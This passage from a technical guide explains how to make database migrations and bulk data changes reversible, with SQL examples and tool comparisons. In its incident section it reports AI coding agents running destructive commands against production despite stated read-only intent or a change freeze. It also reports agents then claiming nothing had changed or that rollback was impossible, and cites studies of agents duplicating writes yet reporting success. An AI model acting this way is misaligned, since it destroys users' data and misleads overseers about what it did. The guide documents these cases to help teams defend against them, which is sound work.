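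An agent can't rely on this error to tell whether data will survive. Rails will reverse the removal of a column without an error if the migration names the column's type, because that is enough to rebuild the structure. The data is still lost, as in the earlier example, where the `phone` column came back empty.

Python's tools have the same gap. Django, a web framework, can reverse the removal of a column that allows empty values or has a default, but it fills the recreated column with empty values or that default. Django raises an error if a step runs custom Python code and the developer has not supplied code to reverse it. Alembic generates a downgrade function that adds a dropped column back, and a developer who wants the downgrade to stop instead has to write the error into the function. In all of these tools, a migration that reverses without an error may still have destroyed data.

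Prisma avoids some of the confusion by having no down migrations. A rollback is another migration, which the developer plans, reads and applies like any other. The documentation says that dropping a column deletes its contents "for good" and suggests copying them into another table first. When a plan would drop a column, the planning command asks for confirmation or an option that names the exact column. Prisma then marks the migration as destructive.

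Prisma asks for confirmation only at the planning stage. `prisma db migrate`, which applies the migration, runs destructive operations without asking, so a team that lets an agent run it must review the migration first. Afterwards, `prisma db verify` reports success once the tables match the intended structure, so it too would pass on an empty column. Prisma 8 gives every operation a machine-readable label of additive, widening, data or destructive. A team could use that label to block any destructive migration until a person approves it, which is more dependable than relying on a reviewer to spot one `DROP` among forty lines.

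### Agents that ran schema tools on production

Some of the worst reported losses came from commands that are not meant to change production. Before version 8, Prisma worked out what a database should look like by replaying all the project's migrations in a second, disposable database, called the shadow database. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, published by Prisma, explains that Prisma wiped this database at the start of every run without asking. Some hosting services didn't let Prisma create a shadow database, so the developer had to supply the address of one, and if that address pointed to the production database, Prisma wiped it.

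This happened to Wisp, a company that sells a content management system. According to Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* (July 2026), a Claude Code agent was working in a folder where somebody had left a file with full production credentials. The agent noted "Read-only checks only: no edits, no writes." It then ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command for comparing schemas, and gave the production address as both the database to inspect and the shadow database. Just afterward, it reported that production was healthy and that it had changed nothing.

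Every table that Prisma managed was empty. The program still worked, so returning customers received new accounts, the first of them 72 seconds after the command. The team first suspected a mass deletion, but PostgreSQL's counters showed almost no deleted rows and the table in which Prisma records its migrations was missing, which suggested that the schema had been rebuilt. Wisp then found the command in the agent's saved session log. The account is the company's own, but the times in the log and the database match, which makes this the best documented of these cases.

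Less than three weeks later, the same command wiped a database on Supabase, a hosting service for PostgreSQL. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates this to 28 July. A developer had given Claude Opus 5 access to production to repair the schema of a personal project. The agent supplied the production address as the shadow database, and the command dropped all 22 tables. The news report *What Happens When You Let an AI Touch Production* (2026) adds that Prisma rebuilt the structure from an old, incomplete set of migrations. About 130 records of tools and 21 saved comparisons disappeared, and a couple of tables were not recreated at all.

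The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content, partly from backups, so the change was recoverable with loss. All these details come from the developer's Reddit post, which included the agent's messages, including one in which it admitted wiping the database. Nobody else appears to have checked the number of tables or records. The cause is easier to believe because other people have described the same accident.

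Some reports of this mistake don't mention an agent. In *Production PostgreSQL data wiped*, yousefnijim (2026), a customer of the hosting company Railway, reported on 17 July that 37 tables had come back with the correct structure but no rows. All 44 migrations showed as applied, so a check of the migration history would have found nothing wrong. According to an automated reply from Railway, its databases have no automatic backups unless the customer sets them up, and the company does not recover data lost through a user's own actions. The customer apparently could not undo the change. Two other Railway customers, yura250292 (2026) in *Production Data Loss* and bushmasterhtps in *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command*, described the same command wiping production. These are also the users' own accounts.

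Blocking only commands with alarming names is not enough. A rule against `migrate reset` or `DROP TABLE` would have allowed `migrate diff`, which sounds harmless. A team on an older Prisma version should check that every use of `--shadow-database-url` points to an empty local database.

Other losses came from schema-sync commands, which change a database directly to match the schema in the project's files. They may delete anything in the database that the files do not mention. Drizzle, another TypeScript tool, has one called `drizzle-kit push`, and its `--force` option skips the confirmation. A web agency's post, *What happens when you let an AI agent loose*, describes a case from early 2026 in which a Claude Code agent ran this command in the background against a production database on Railway. The user reported losing more than 60 tables, including months of trading data, with no backup.

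This case has the weakest evidence because it comes from one user's account, which the agency retold from a report on GitHub. The lack of a backup is, however, consistent with Railway's reply to the other customer. Madden cites a similar GitHub report, in which a request to add one field to a schema ended with 87 dropped tables because the project's settings pointed at production.

An agent may also wrongly report that damage can't be undone. In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a company whose users build applications by describing them, dropped every table in investor Jason Lemkin's production database during a change freeze he had imposed. Tianzhou (2026), in *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database*, reports that the agent had run a schema-sync command and then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Replit's restore function worked. Responders should check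 the database and its backups before accepting an agent's claim that nothing changed or that nothing can be done.

Replit no longer lets its agent modify the production database directly. The agent can still change the structure of the development database, and Replit applies those changes to production when the user publishes the application. If the agent deletes a column or table in development, publishing deletes it in production too, so the user has to review the changes before publishing.

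Madden argues that such accidents are failures of the tools more than of the agents, since warnings often include the option that bypasses them. People have also made the shadow database mistake without any agent, which supports his view. Prisma 6.15 already refused to run the most destructive commands when it detected an agent, until a person agreed. Version 8 has no shadow database and no reset command, and it runs a migration only if the database is at the exact version the migration expects. These are the company's claims about its own product. Even with these changes, an agent can still pass `-y` to accept the listed deletions when it syncs a development schema, and one that holds the production password can bypass Prisma altogether.

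## Replacing a column with forward-only migrations

Forward-only teams never run down migrations in production. This works best when few changes need reversing, which teams usually achieve through expand and contract. They add the new structure beside the old one, move code and data across, and then remove the old structure. In *Parallel Change (Or Expand, Migrate, and Contract)*, Santos credits Joshua Kerievsky with the technique and mentions a 2010 talk that explained it.

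Suppose the shop keeps each customer's name in one column, `full_name`, and wants to replace it with `given_name` and `family_name` so that its emails can begin "Dear Amara". The database is PostgreSQL, `full_name` cannot be empty, and the 2,000,000 customers have ids from 1 to 2,000,000. The current code, version A, reads and writes `full_name`. Version B still reads `full_name` but writes all three columns. Version C reads the new columns and writes all three. Version D reads and writes only the new columns. Version E is the shop's next ordinary release.

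| Day | Change | Code | What a code rollback needs | If the team stops here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add two empty columns | A | Nothing | Two unused columns |
| 2 | Deploy B | B | Nothing | Some names in both forms |
| 3 | Backfill, then compare | B | Nothing, but the team must repeat the backfill later | Every name in both forms |
| 8 | Deploy C | C | Nothing | Every name in both forms, and double writes for good |
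| 15 | Deploy D | D | Nothing for C; for B, a script that refills `full_name` | An outdated column that somebody may read by mistake |
| 50 | Drop `full_name` | E | Nothing for D; C and older versions no longer work | The change is complete |

Stopping early loses no data at any point before day 50. Deploying D is the last step that the team can fully undo.

### Adding the columns and writing to both

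```sql
SET lock_timeout = '2s';
ALTER TABLE customers
  ADD COLUMN given_name text,
  ADD COLUMN family_name text;
```

PostgreSQL briefly needs exclusive access to the table to add a column. If a long report is reading the table, the command waits, and every later query waits behind it. With the two-second limit, the command is cancelled and the team can try again later. Version A keeps working because it doesn't query the new columns. One exception, according to the makers of Atlas, a tool for managing schema changes, is programs that fetch every column with `SELECT *` and expect a fixed number of them.

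On day 2 the team deploys B. When a customer changes her name, B saves it in both forms:

```sql
UPDATE customers
SET full_name = 'Amara Okafor',
    given_name = 'Amara', family_name = 'Okafor'
WHERE id = 1;
```

During the 45-minute deployment, servers still running A save only `full_name`. If one of them changes a name that B has already split, the new columns keep the outdated name. The backfill must therefore wait until all 40 servers run B, and it must cover every row, including those whose new columns already have values. A rollback from B to A causes the same problem, so the team must repeat the backfill after it deploys B again.

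Other programs, such as a customer-support tool or a nightly import, may write names too. A trigger, a function that the database runs on each write, covers all of them. *Schema changes and the power of expand-contract with pgroll* (Farries, 2024) recommends keeping double writes in the database rather than the application. Neon, a PostgreSQL hosting company, warns in its guide *Zero downtime schema migrations with pgroll* that bugs in hand-written double-write code can silently corrupt data.

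### Backfilling in 400 batches, then comparing

On day 3 a script fills the new columns for existing customers, 5,000 at a time:

```sql
UPDATE customers
SET given_name  = split_part(full_name, ' ', 1),
    family_name = split_part(full_name, ' ', 2)
WHERE id BETWEEN 1 AND 5000;
```

The next batch covers ids 5,001 to 10,000, and the 400th ends at 2,000,000. If each batch takes half a second and the script then pauses for 1.5 seconds, the backfill takes about 13 minutes. A single `UPDATE` for the whole table would be simpler to write, but PostgreSQL would keep every changed row locked until it had updated the last one, and a customer saving a new address could wait for minutes. If the script stops halfway, the team can restart it from the beginning, because each batch computes its values from `full_name` and gives the same result every time.

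The code-hosting company GitLab does this copying in background jobs for its very large tables. According to GitLab's *Avoiding downtime in migrations*, a long copy inside an ordinary migration can delay the deployment and put heavy load on the database.

The team then joins the two new names and counts the customers for whom the result differs from the original:

```sql
SELECT count(*) FROM customers
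WHERE concat_ws(' ', given_name, family_name)
      IS DISTINCT FROM full_name;
```

The answer should be 0, but it is 160,000. The script kept only the first two words of each name, so 150,000 longer names lost their ending, and Maria García López became Maria García. The other 10,000 customers have a single name, which gained a stray space. None of this has reached a customer, since B still reads `full_name`. The team changes the rule in the script and in B so that it splits at the last space:

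```sql
SET given_name  = regexp_replace(full_name, ' [^ ]*$', ''),
    family_name = substring(full_name from ' ([^ ]*)$')
```

After another 13 minutes the count is 0, which proves only that no text is missing. Maria's family names are García López, and the new rule has put García with her given name, but the two columns still combine to give her correct full name. No query can find such cases, so somebody should read a few hundred of the longer names before the shop relies on the split.

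### Moving the readers, then the writers

On day 8 the team deploys C, which shows two name fields on the account page, and Maria can correct her entry. C also joins the two names and saves the result in `full_name`. If C proves faulty, the team redeploys B without running any SQL, because `full_name` is up to date. B should write the name columns only when the name itself has changed. Otherwise, when Maria changes her address, B will split her name at the last space again and undo her correction.

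Double writing is not a backup, however. If C saves a wrong name, it saves it in both forms.

Before the team deploys D on day 15, the old column must accept empty values:

```sql
ALTER TABLE customers ALTER COLUMN full_name DROP NOT NULL;
```

D registers customers without a `full_name`, and the database would otherwise reject them. GitLab uses the same order. It removes a NOT NULL constraint before deploying code that leaves values empty, and adds one only after the code has stopped leaving them empty.

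From then on `full_name` goes out of date. If 1,000 customers register each day, 35,000 of them have no `full_name` by day 50. The team can still return to C with no extra work. To return to B, it first redeploys C, which starts writing `full_name` again, and then runs this update in batches:

```sql
UPDATE customers
SET full_name = concat_ws(' ', given_name, family_name)
WHERE full_name IS DISTINCT FROM
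      concat_ws(' ', given_name, family_name);
```

After that B finds a current name for everybody.

### What must be true before the drop

The final migration is one line, with the same lock limit as on day 1:

```sql
ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN full_name;
```

Almost every name in `full_name` is now also in the new columns, but only `full_name` still has names that no program has changed since day 15. Suppose D contains a helper that standardizes capitalization and turns McDonald into Mcdonald. While `full_name` exists, the team can find the damaged names with the comparison query and repair them. After dropping the column, the team can repair them only from a copy of it.

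No program may still be reading the column when it is dropped. A search of the shop's code finds the obvious uses but misses a report in a separate analytics tool. If the team has turned on `pg_stat_statements`, a PostgreSQL extension that records which queries run, the team can clear the record on day 16 and look for `full_name` at the end of the wait. A stricter test is to rename the column to `full_name_unused` for the last week. Programs that still need it then fail with an error, and renaming it back takes one command. This test doesn't reveal views, which are stored queries, because they keep working after the rename. However, PostgreSQL won't drop a column that a view uses unless the command includes `CASCADE`, which also deletes the view. A reviewer who finds `CASCADE` in an agent's migration should check what else it would delete.

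Frameworks can also read a column that the code never mentions. Rails, for example, loads the list of columns when a program starts and reuses it. GitLab therefore tells the code to ignore the column in one release, drops the column in the next, and removes the ignore rule in a third. GitLab expanded its explanation of the ignore step after a production incident, according to its *Update "Avoiding downtime in migrations" docs*.

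The previous version must not need the column either, so the shop ships E during the wait. If E fails after the drop, the team can return to D, which works without `full_name`. If the team had dropped the column right after deploying D, the previous version would have been C, which fails whenever it tries to save a name.

The team also needs a copy:

```sql
CREATE TABLE full_name_copy AS
SELECT id, full_name FROM customers;
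```

No code has written to the column since every server moved to D, so the team can take this copy at any time during the wait without missing a change. The copy is roughly 100 MB. The team should export it to storage the agent cannot reach and, because it contains personal data, set a date for deleting it.

Then somebody has to rehearse the restore on a staging database of the same size. They drop the column, add it again, fill it from the copy by matching ids, and count the rows that differ. The rehearsal also shows how long a restore takes. The copy has no usable data for customers who registered after day 15, so the script has to join the new names for them.

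The wait should be longer than the longest gap between runs of any job that uses the table. The shop runs a month-end report, so 14 days could pass without anyone noticing that the report needs `full_name`, whereas 35 days always include a month end. The wait is longer than Amazon's usual bake period of a few days because dropping a column leaves no earlier version to return to.

### The same change in one migration

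A hurried developer, or an agent told to "split the name column", might write all of this as a single file:

```sql
BEGIN;
ALTER TABLE customers
  ADD COLUMN given_name text, ADD COLUMN family_name text;
UPDATE customers
SET given_name  = split_part(full_name, ' ', 1),
    family_name = split_part(full_name, ' ', 2);
ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN full_name;
COMMIT;
```

A migration that replaces the column in one step looks careful because it runs in a transaction, and it passes on a test database with ten customers who each have two names. In *Expand/Contract*, Hodgson (2023) calls changing both sides at once a "big bang" and says it is the easiest method, but it requires downtime.

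The shop takes none. The migration starts at 14:00 and blocks all use of the customer table for two minutes while about ten orders wait. At 14:02 it commits, and the deployment tool begins replacing A with the new version on four servers every five minutes. The servers still running A query a column that no longer exists. If every order needs the customer's name, about 110 orders fail before the last server switches to the new version at 14:47.

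At 15:00 warehouse staff report parcels addressed to Maria García, without López. Rolling back the code usually works, so the team does that. Now all 40 servers run A and every query for `full_name` fails, causing a full outage.

Somebody then writes the reverse migration, which adds an empty `full_name`, so the site comes back with blank names. Joining the two new columns fills most of them correctly, but 150,000 customers get a shortened name because their complete names were only in the dropped column. The team needs a backup to recover those. In the staged version, the team lost 13 minutes to the same faulty rule and nobody was affected.

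Putting the column drop in a separate file does not help if the deployment tool runs both files in the same run. A reviewer has to check when each migration will run as well as what it contains.

### Whether to write down migrations at all

Spatie, which maintains more than 300 open-source packages, doesn't use down migrations, as Van der Herten explains in *Why I don't use down migrations*. When outsiders offer to add them to a package, he usually thanks them and declines. He argues that down migrations are probably the least tested code in most applications, since hardly anybody checks whether a complicated data change can be reversed. Removing a table also deletes any records users have added to it since the deployment. He gives the example of a name field split in two, which becomes hard to reverse once users have edited their names. When Spatie needs to undo something, its developers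 study the situation and write a new migration by hand.

One of the founders of Atlas reached the same view after working on projects with thousands of down files and never running one on a real system. His company interviewed many engineers and found only one team that routinely used down files in production, and that team was unhappy with them. These are a vendor's interviews, so they can't show how rare the practice is. Independently of the interviews, he argues that a developer writes the down file before the migration runs and assumes that it will succeed, whereas teams often need to reverse one that failed halfway. Automated rollback also lacks the down file it needs, because a pipeline that redeploys last week's version fetches last week's files, which don't include the down file for this week's migration.

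*Rollback guidance* from Redgate, which sells database tools, adds that every down script is one more thing to review and test before a release.

Down migrations are useful outside production. Atlas originally left them out, but its users kept asking how to undo local experiments or return a test database to an earlier version. Most of GitLab's sample migrations include a down method. One of these methods recreates a dropped `updated_at` column without its values, which is usually enough for a test database.

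Atlas now offers a `migrate down` command that doesn't need a file of reverse statements written in advance. It inspects the database's current state, works out which statements would return it to the earlier version, and by default checks that they would delete no data. On PostgreSQL it runs the whole plan in one transaction if it can. On MySQL it reverses one statement at a time and records each success, so a second run can continue from where a failed one stopped. A team can also require a person to approve the plan.

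In the shop, this command would remove the two empty columns on day 1. On day 3 its check would find 2,000,000 given names and stop. After the final drop it could add `full_name` again, but the column would be empty. Planning from the actual state solves the problem of half-finished migrations and prevents accidental deletions, but it doesn't recover lost data.

A Prisma rollback is a new migration. Prisma compares it to `git revert`, which adds a commit that cancels an earlier one and leaves both in the history. A database that never received the original migration runs neither it nor its reversal. The history therefore stays accurate, which helps anyone who later has to work out what an agent did. Prisma cannot yet test a migration on a temporary copy of the database, so teams have to arrange that test themselves.

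Spatie, Atlas and Prisma all reject relying on rollback scripts that were written months earlier and haven't been tried since. They differ on whether a tool or a person should plan the reversal, but it matters more that someone checks the affected columns for data before it runs.

### Rolling forward during an outage

The serious objection to forward-only migrations is that repairs are slow, because customers keep seeing errors while somebody writes a migration, has it reviewed and runs it. Xata's *Zero-downtime, reversible* says of undoing a change with another migration: "Under pressure, this goes wrong." Farries, who works on the same company's migration tool, calls forward-only fixes the default "(and dangerous)" approach. Xata has a product to promote, but the shop at 15:05 is a fair example of the problem. Even if an agent writes the repair in seconds, someone still has to do the harder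 work of judging whether it is right, and the migration that caused the outage may have been written just as quickly.

Forward-only teams reply that rolling back code shouldn't require a schema change. If each migration only adds something, the previous version of the code runs on the new schema. Atlas's makers relied on this in their earlier jobs and left the database alone when they had to return to an older version. In the staged example, the team can go from C back to B without touching a table and decide about the columns later.

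Redeploying the old code works as a rollback only if the team staged the schema change so that the old code still runs. A team that forbids down migrations but ships renames and drops together with the code has no quick way to roll back. Redeploying also doesn't help when the schema change itself causes the problem, such as a new index that slows every order or a new constraint that rejects valid ones. The team then has to alter the schema during the incident, so a prepared and tested script for removing the index or constraint is worth having, even if the team doesn't call it a down migration.

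Staging also takes effort. The shop needs three deployments and about seven weeks to replace one column. Neon lists the coordination, the double-write code and the custom backfill as drawbacks of doing this by hand. Teams that tire of the process may never get to removing the old column, and Farries warns that adding fields without removing any leaves a bloated schema. For a small internal tool, taking the service offline for ten minutes on a Sunday, with a tested backup, may be the better choice.

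### Tools that can reverse a finished schema change

Some tools handle the double writing and keep the old schema available after the new one is in use. Xata's *pgroll* is an open-source example for PostgreSQL 14 and later. Its `start` command adds the new columns under temporary names, fills them in batches (10,000 rows by default), and installs triggers that copy each write between the old and new columns in both directions. It then creates a set of views for each version of the schema. Each program selects a version through the `search_path` connection setting, so old and new code can run at the same time on the same tables.

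The developer writes an `up` expression that converts old values to new ones and a `down` expression that converts new values to old ones. In *How pgroll works under the hood*, Farries (2023) demonstrates this with a migration that makes descriptions required for 100,000 test users, about half of whom have none. The `up` expression generates text for the missing descriptions. When he then adds a user called Bob without a description through the old schema, the old view still shows no description, and the new view shows "description for Bob".

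According to a reply on pgroll's GitHub page, when a column is dropped, the `down` expression supplies the value that old programs read from that column. The shop would use it to join the two names into `full_name`.

Until somebody runs `pgroll complete`, one command can remove the new schema and its temporary columns without affecting programs that use the old schema. The team can keep this option open for as long as it wants, whether an hour or a month, but every write takes extra work in the meantime. Running `pgroll complete` drops the old column, after which the migration can't be rolled back.

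Xata promises "no data loss" from a rollback, which is true of anything that the triggers copy back to the old schema. But if a newly added column has no counterpart there, a rollback deletes whatever was stored in it, such as delivery notes typed by customers, just as a down migration would.

Neon's guide, updated in September 2026, describes two practical conditions. First, `search_path` belongs to a database session, so drivers that don't keep a session open can't use it, and the pgroll commands need a direct connection. Second, when pgroll converts an ordinary SQL migration into its own format, it may leave the `up` and `down` expressions marked as unfinished. A person should write or at least read these, because a wrong `up` expression fills the new column with wrong values for every customer. Reviewers should also look for the option `--complete` after `start`. It performs both phases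 at once, which is sensible for a first, empty table but removes the rollback window for any other.

PlanetScale, a database hosting company, has offered another way to reverse schema changes in its MySQL-compatible databases since March 2022, according to *Revert a schema change* (2022). Guevara and Noach describe how it works in *Behind the scenes*. To drop a column, the service creates an empty second table without the column, copies the rows into it while also applying new writes, and swaps the two tables when they match. Other tools for changing large tables stop there, but PlanetScale keeps copying new writes into the old table, so a revert only has to swap the tables back. This restores the dropped column with its values and keeps the data written in the meantime.

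According to PlanetScale's *Deploy requests*, a schema change can be reverted for 30 minutes and is then permanent. A change made with the faster "instant" option, which is available for dropping a column, can't be reverted at all. A revert loses any data that users put into newly added columns. If it restores a dropped column, users who registered after the drop have no value in it.

A revert can also fail. If a change widened a column from 10 characters to 50 and somebody has since saved a 30-character value, that value doesn't fit in the old table, and PlanetScale won't swap the tables back. The revert also fails if the team drops a required column that has no default and new rows arrive before the revert. The shop's `full_name` was such a column until day 15. Dropping it before then would probably have cut the 30-minute revert window to one or two minutes, because someone registers every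 86 seconds. The staged plan keeps the full 30 minutes by making the column optional first.

A half-hour window suits faults that show up at once, such as a page that fails for everybody. It wouldn't have helped the shop in the single-migration example, where the warehouse noticed the shortened names 58 minutes after the commit. With pgroll, the team could still have rolled back then if it hadn't yet run `complete`.

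### Running destructive migrations separately

In most projects, a deployment runs all pending migrations, so the migration that drops a column goes out with the code that stops using it. GitLab's developers instead put migrations that remove something in a separate folder of post-deployment migrations, which run after all servers have the new version. GitLab's *Post Deployment Migrations* lists removing columns and tables, and cleaning up data left by a bug, as typical uses.

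GitLab.com, the company's own service, runs post-deploy migrations in a separate pipeline from code deployments. The pipeline runs daily, at the release managers' discretion. GitLab announced this separation in *The post-deploy migrations execution is changing* and noted that the pipeline does not run at weekends or during freezes on production changes. A release can therefore be deployed and rolled back several times before anyone drops the column it no longer uses.

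A team can copy the arrangement with two folders and two commands. It can then let the agent's credentials run the first folder and require a person's credentials for the second. This works only if the agent's database account can't drop columns, because otherwise the agent could run the statement directly.

In GitLab, `rake db:migrate` runs regular and post-deployment migrations together unless the environment variable `SKIP_POST_DEPLOYMENT_MIGRATIONS` is set. An agent that deploys from a fresh terminal without that variable would run the drops before the new code is in place.

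## Transforming stored data so that the old values can be recovered

When the shop split its customers' names, it kept the old column until the new ones had proved reliable. Many other data changes, such as a price rise or a cleanup of addresses, overwrite each value, and after the commit the table holds only the result. None of the four relational databases that Kaya and colleagues tested can undo a committed change, so the team has to calculate the old values from the new ones or take them from a copy made beforehand.

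### When the new values are enough

A team can calculate the old values from the new ones only if no two different old values produced the same new value. It must also know which rows changed and have a practical way to reverse the calculation.

Converting prices from euros to cents passes this test if no price has more than two decimals. €19.99 becomes 1999, and dividing by 100 gives €19.99 again. The script must also use exact decimal arithmetic. In Python's ordinary floating-point numbers, `19.99 * 100` comes out slightly below 1999, so a script that cuts off the decimals stores 1998, the same value as for €19.98.

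Rounding cannot be reversed because it turns different values into the same one. Suppose the shop stores the price of a screw in euros with four decimals, and an agent rounds the column to two. All 100 possible prices from 0.0850 to 0.0949 become 0.09. An order of 10,000 screws that used to cost €850 now costs €900, and the old price can't be recovered from the table.

A 10% rise on prices stored in whole cents can be reversed by dividing the new price by 1.1 and rounding. This works because prices one cent apart end up 1.1 cents apart before rounding, so rounding never merges two of them. Cutting the new price by 10% doesn't restore the old one. For example, €10.00 rises to €11.00, then falls to €9.90. *Revisable by Design* defines an action as reversible if some second action, run after it, leaves everything exactly as it was, so the cut doesn't qualify as that second action.

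A 10% cut on its own leaves prices that were one cent apart only 0.9 cents apart, so some of them merge when rounded to whole cents. Five cents becomes 4.5, which rounds up to 5, and six cents becomes 5.4, which also rounds to 5. The same happens to every adjacent pair of prices ending in 5 and 6, so €19.95 and €19.96 both become €17.96.

The rounding rule determines which prices merge. According to MySQL's *Rounding Behavior*, exact decimal numbers round halves up, while floating-point numbers on many systems round them to the nearest even number. A message in the PostgreSQL mailing list's *Rounding Double Precision or Numeric* (2017) describes the same difference in PostgreSQL. Rounding to even turns 4.5 into 4, so a price of five cents merges with four cents instead of six. Anyone who calculates old prices outside the database needs to use the same rule the database used.

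A merger does harm only if both old values occur in the table. A shop whose prices all end in 95 or 99 could reverse the cut. This query lists the collisions before anybody changes anything:

```sql
SELECT round(price_cents * 0.9) AS new_price,
       count(DISTINCT price_cents) AS old_prices
FROM products
GROUP BY new_price
HAVING count(DISTINCT price_cents) > 1;
```

Trimming spaces can also make different text values identical. If "A-17 " and "A-17" both become "A-17", nobody can tell afterwards which rows had the space. Merging duplicate customers loses more information. Suppose Amara has accounts 1 and 900, and a script moves the orders from 900 to 1 and deletes account 900. Even if the team recreates the account, it can't tell which of her seven orders belonged there. To undo the merge, the team would have needed to save the deleted row and the old account number of each moved order.

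Testing for collisions isn't enough to show that old values can be recovered. Hashing replaces a value with a fixed-length code, and two phone numbers practically never produce the same code, but no formula recovers the number from the code. Someone who knows the method could hash all ten billion ten-digit numbers and compare the results, which takes a modern graphics card minutes at most. That search won't work if the script mixed in a secret that nobody kept.

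*Enhanced Inversion of Schema Evolution with Provenance* (2022) examines 15 common operations on a database's structure and finds that most have no exact inverse. Copying a column can be reversed exactly, but other operations can lose rows that have no match in another table, and those rows can't be rebuilt from the result. Storing provenance, a record of where each value came from, allows a better inverse in many of these cases.

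### Why a retry can raise prices by 21%

An agent runs a command to raise prices by 10%, the connection times out, and the agent runs the command again. If both runs take effect, prices rise by 21%, because 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. This update is not idempotent, meaning that running it twice doesn't give the same result as running it once.

The agent can't tell from the timeout whether the first run took effect. The Build's *commitment issues* gives the example of an update that adds 100,000 to a balance and loses its connection at `COMMIT`. PostgreSQL has a function that returns the status of such a transaction. But EnterpriseDB, a company that sells PostgreSQL products, points out that the program must fetch the transaction's ID before it sends `COMMIT`. An agent typing a quick update probably hasn't done that.

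Before repeating the command, the agent should check both the prices and PostgreSQL's list of running statements, `pg_stat_activity`. If its client gives up after 30 seconds while the server is still working, the agent may check a few products and still see the old prices, because nothing has committed yet. If it then repeats the command, the second update waits for the first and raises the already raised prices.

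Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured this on simulated services such as billing and email. Six leading models were told to do everything exactly once. When a write had succeeded and only the confirmation was lost, they duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked first and saw the result. When the original request was still in progress, they duplicated it in 56% of runs. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. The percentages may not carry over to databases, which behave somewhat differently, but a slow database update can also still be in progress when an agent retries it.

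*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) accepts a retry only if there is proof that the first attempt ended without effect and cannot take effect later, or if the receiving system guarantees that it will carry out the same request only once.

### Marker columns and batch logs

A team can build that guarantee into the database. One way is to add a marker column that records which rows have already had the rise:

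```sql
ALTER TABLE products
  ADD COLUMN raised_oct boolean NOT NULL DEFAULT false;

UPDATE products
SET price_cents = round(price_cents * 1.1), raised_oct = true
WHERE category = 'kitchen' AND NOT raised_oct;
```

A second run finds no unmarked rows and changes nothing. If it starts while the first is still running, PostgreSQL makes it wait and then checks the marker again. But if somebody later adds a product at the new price level, that product is unmarked, so a retry the next day would wrongly raise its price.

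A batch log avoids the extra column. It is a small table whose primary key combines the name of the job and the number of the batch, so it can hold each combination only once:

```sql
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO batch_log (job, batch) VALUES ('rise-oct', 7);
UPDATE products
SET price_cents = round(price_cents * 1.1)
WHERE category = 'kitchen' AND id BETWEEN 6001 AND 7000;
COMMIT;
```

The log entry and the new prices commit together or not at all. If batch 7 has already run, the insert fails and PostgreSQL rejects the rest of the transaction. MySQL and SQLite would still run the `UPDATE` after the failed insert, so on those databases the script must stop at the first error.

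*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) includes an accidental example of such a rule working. The experiment dropped the confirmations of successful actions and let two small models retry blindly, which produced duplicates in 53% of trials. The task that ran a schema migration on SQLite produced none, because a uniqueness rule in the database rejected the second attempt.

The job name and batch number must stay the same on every attempt. In one variant of Li's tests, every write accepted an idempotency key, an identifier under which the service acts only once. This cut duplicates from 28% to 4%, and none occurred when the agent reused its original key. In two runs the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced duplicates. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates the key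 from the agent's identity, the action, its content and a time interval. That could fail for a price rise, because a retry in the next interval, or by another agent, would get a different key. Fixed names such as "rise-oct, batch 7" avoid this problem, provided only the script can set them.

Retries can also come from software that the agent doesn't see, such as client libraries that automatically repeat a request after a timeout. When Li switched on such retries, the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. A reviewer should look for retry settings in the script as well as in the agent's instructions.

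### Saving the old values and updating in batches

Saving the old values also protects against applying the same change twice. Suppose the shop has 40,000 products with ids from 1 to 40,000, and the manager wants to raise the prices of the 12,000 kitchen products by 10%.

The first step is a dry run, a `SELECT` with exactly the same condition as the update. It finds 12,350 products because somebody once filed 350 gift vouchers under kitchen goods. Without this check, the update would have raised the price of a €50 voucher to €55. The dry run should also show the lowest and highest new price, which exposes most mistakes in the formula. *Git4Data* (2026) proposes a more thorough version, in which an agent makes the change on a branch of the data, lists the rows that differ and merges only the changes that passed its checks. The first implementation runs on MatrixOne, a cloud database. Teams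 that use another database can rehearse the update on a recent copy of their data.

After excluding the vouchers, the team creates a table for the saved values:

```sql
CREATE TABLE rise_oct_saved (
  id integer PRIMARY KEY,
  old_price integer NOT NULL,
  new_price integer NOT NULL
);
```

The primary key is what ties each saved price to its product, since names can repeat and rows have no fixed order. Each batch then saves and updates in one transaction:

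```sql
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO rise_oct_saved (id, old_price, new_price)
SELECT id, price_cents, round(price_cents * 1.1)
FROM products
WHERE category = 'kitchen' AND id BETWEEN 1 AND 1000
FOR UPDATE;

UPDATE products p
SET price_cents = s.new_price
FROM rise_oct_saved s
WHERE p.id = s.id AND s.id BETWEEN 1 AND 1000;
COMMIT;
```

`FOR UPDATE` locks the selected products so that no one can change a price between the two statements. If an agent repeats the batch, the insert fails because the ids are already there, so this table also serves as a batch log. GitLab's *batched background migrations* likewise requires its jobs to be small and safe to retry.

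The save must also come before the write, which may destroy the information needed to undo it. *CoAgent* (2026), a design for several agents working at once, requires each tool to save whatever its reverse script will need before writing. CoAgent deletes the saved material once the agent's session commits, which is too early for a shop that may not notice a wrong price until the following week. Waghmare and Sufi require confirmation that the save succeeded before the action goes ahead. If the save failed, they treat the action as if it had no undo. The single transaction above also prevents the update if the save fails.

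After each batch, the script compares the number of saved rows with the dry run's count for those ids. It also counts the products whose price differs from `new_price`, which should be 0 unless a colleague has just edited a product. Pausing after the first batch to look at the shop's own pages can catch a wrong formula when only about 300 products, a fortieth of the total, have new prices.

The team should test the reverse script before running the first batch in production. On a copy of the database, someone applies the price rise, edits a few prices by hand as a colleague might, runs the reverse script and compares every price with the original. Only the prices edited by hand should differ.

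Like the copy of `full_name`, the saved table needs a duplicate that the agent can't reach and a deletion date. The change is restorable until that date. Old prices can be kept until after the month-end accounts, but personal data should be deleted sooner. If the shop hashes phone numbers to protect its customers' privacy, a table of the original numbers defeats that purpose for as long as it exists.

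### Reversing after other people have edited the rows

A week later the manager cancels the rise. By then, colleagues have changed some of the prices for their own reasons. The reverse update restores only the prices that still have the value the rise gave them:

```sql
UPDATE products p
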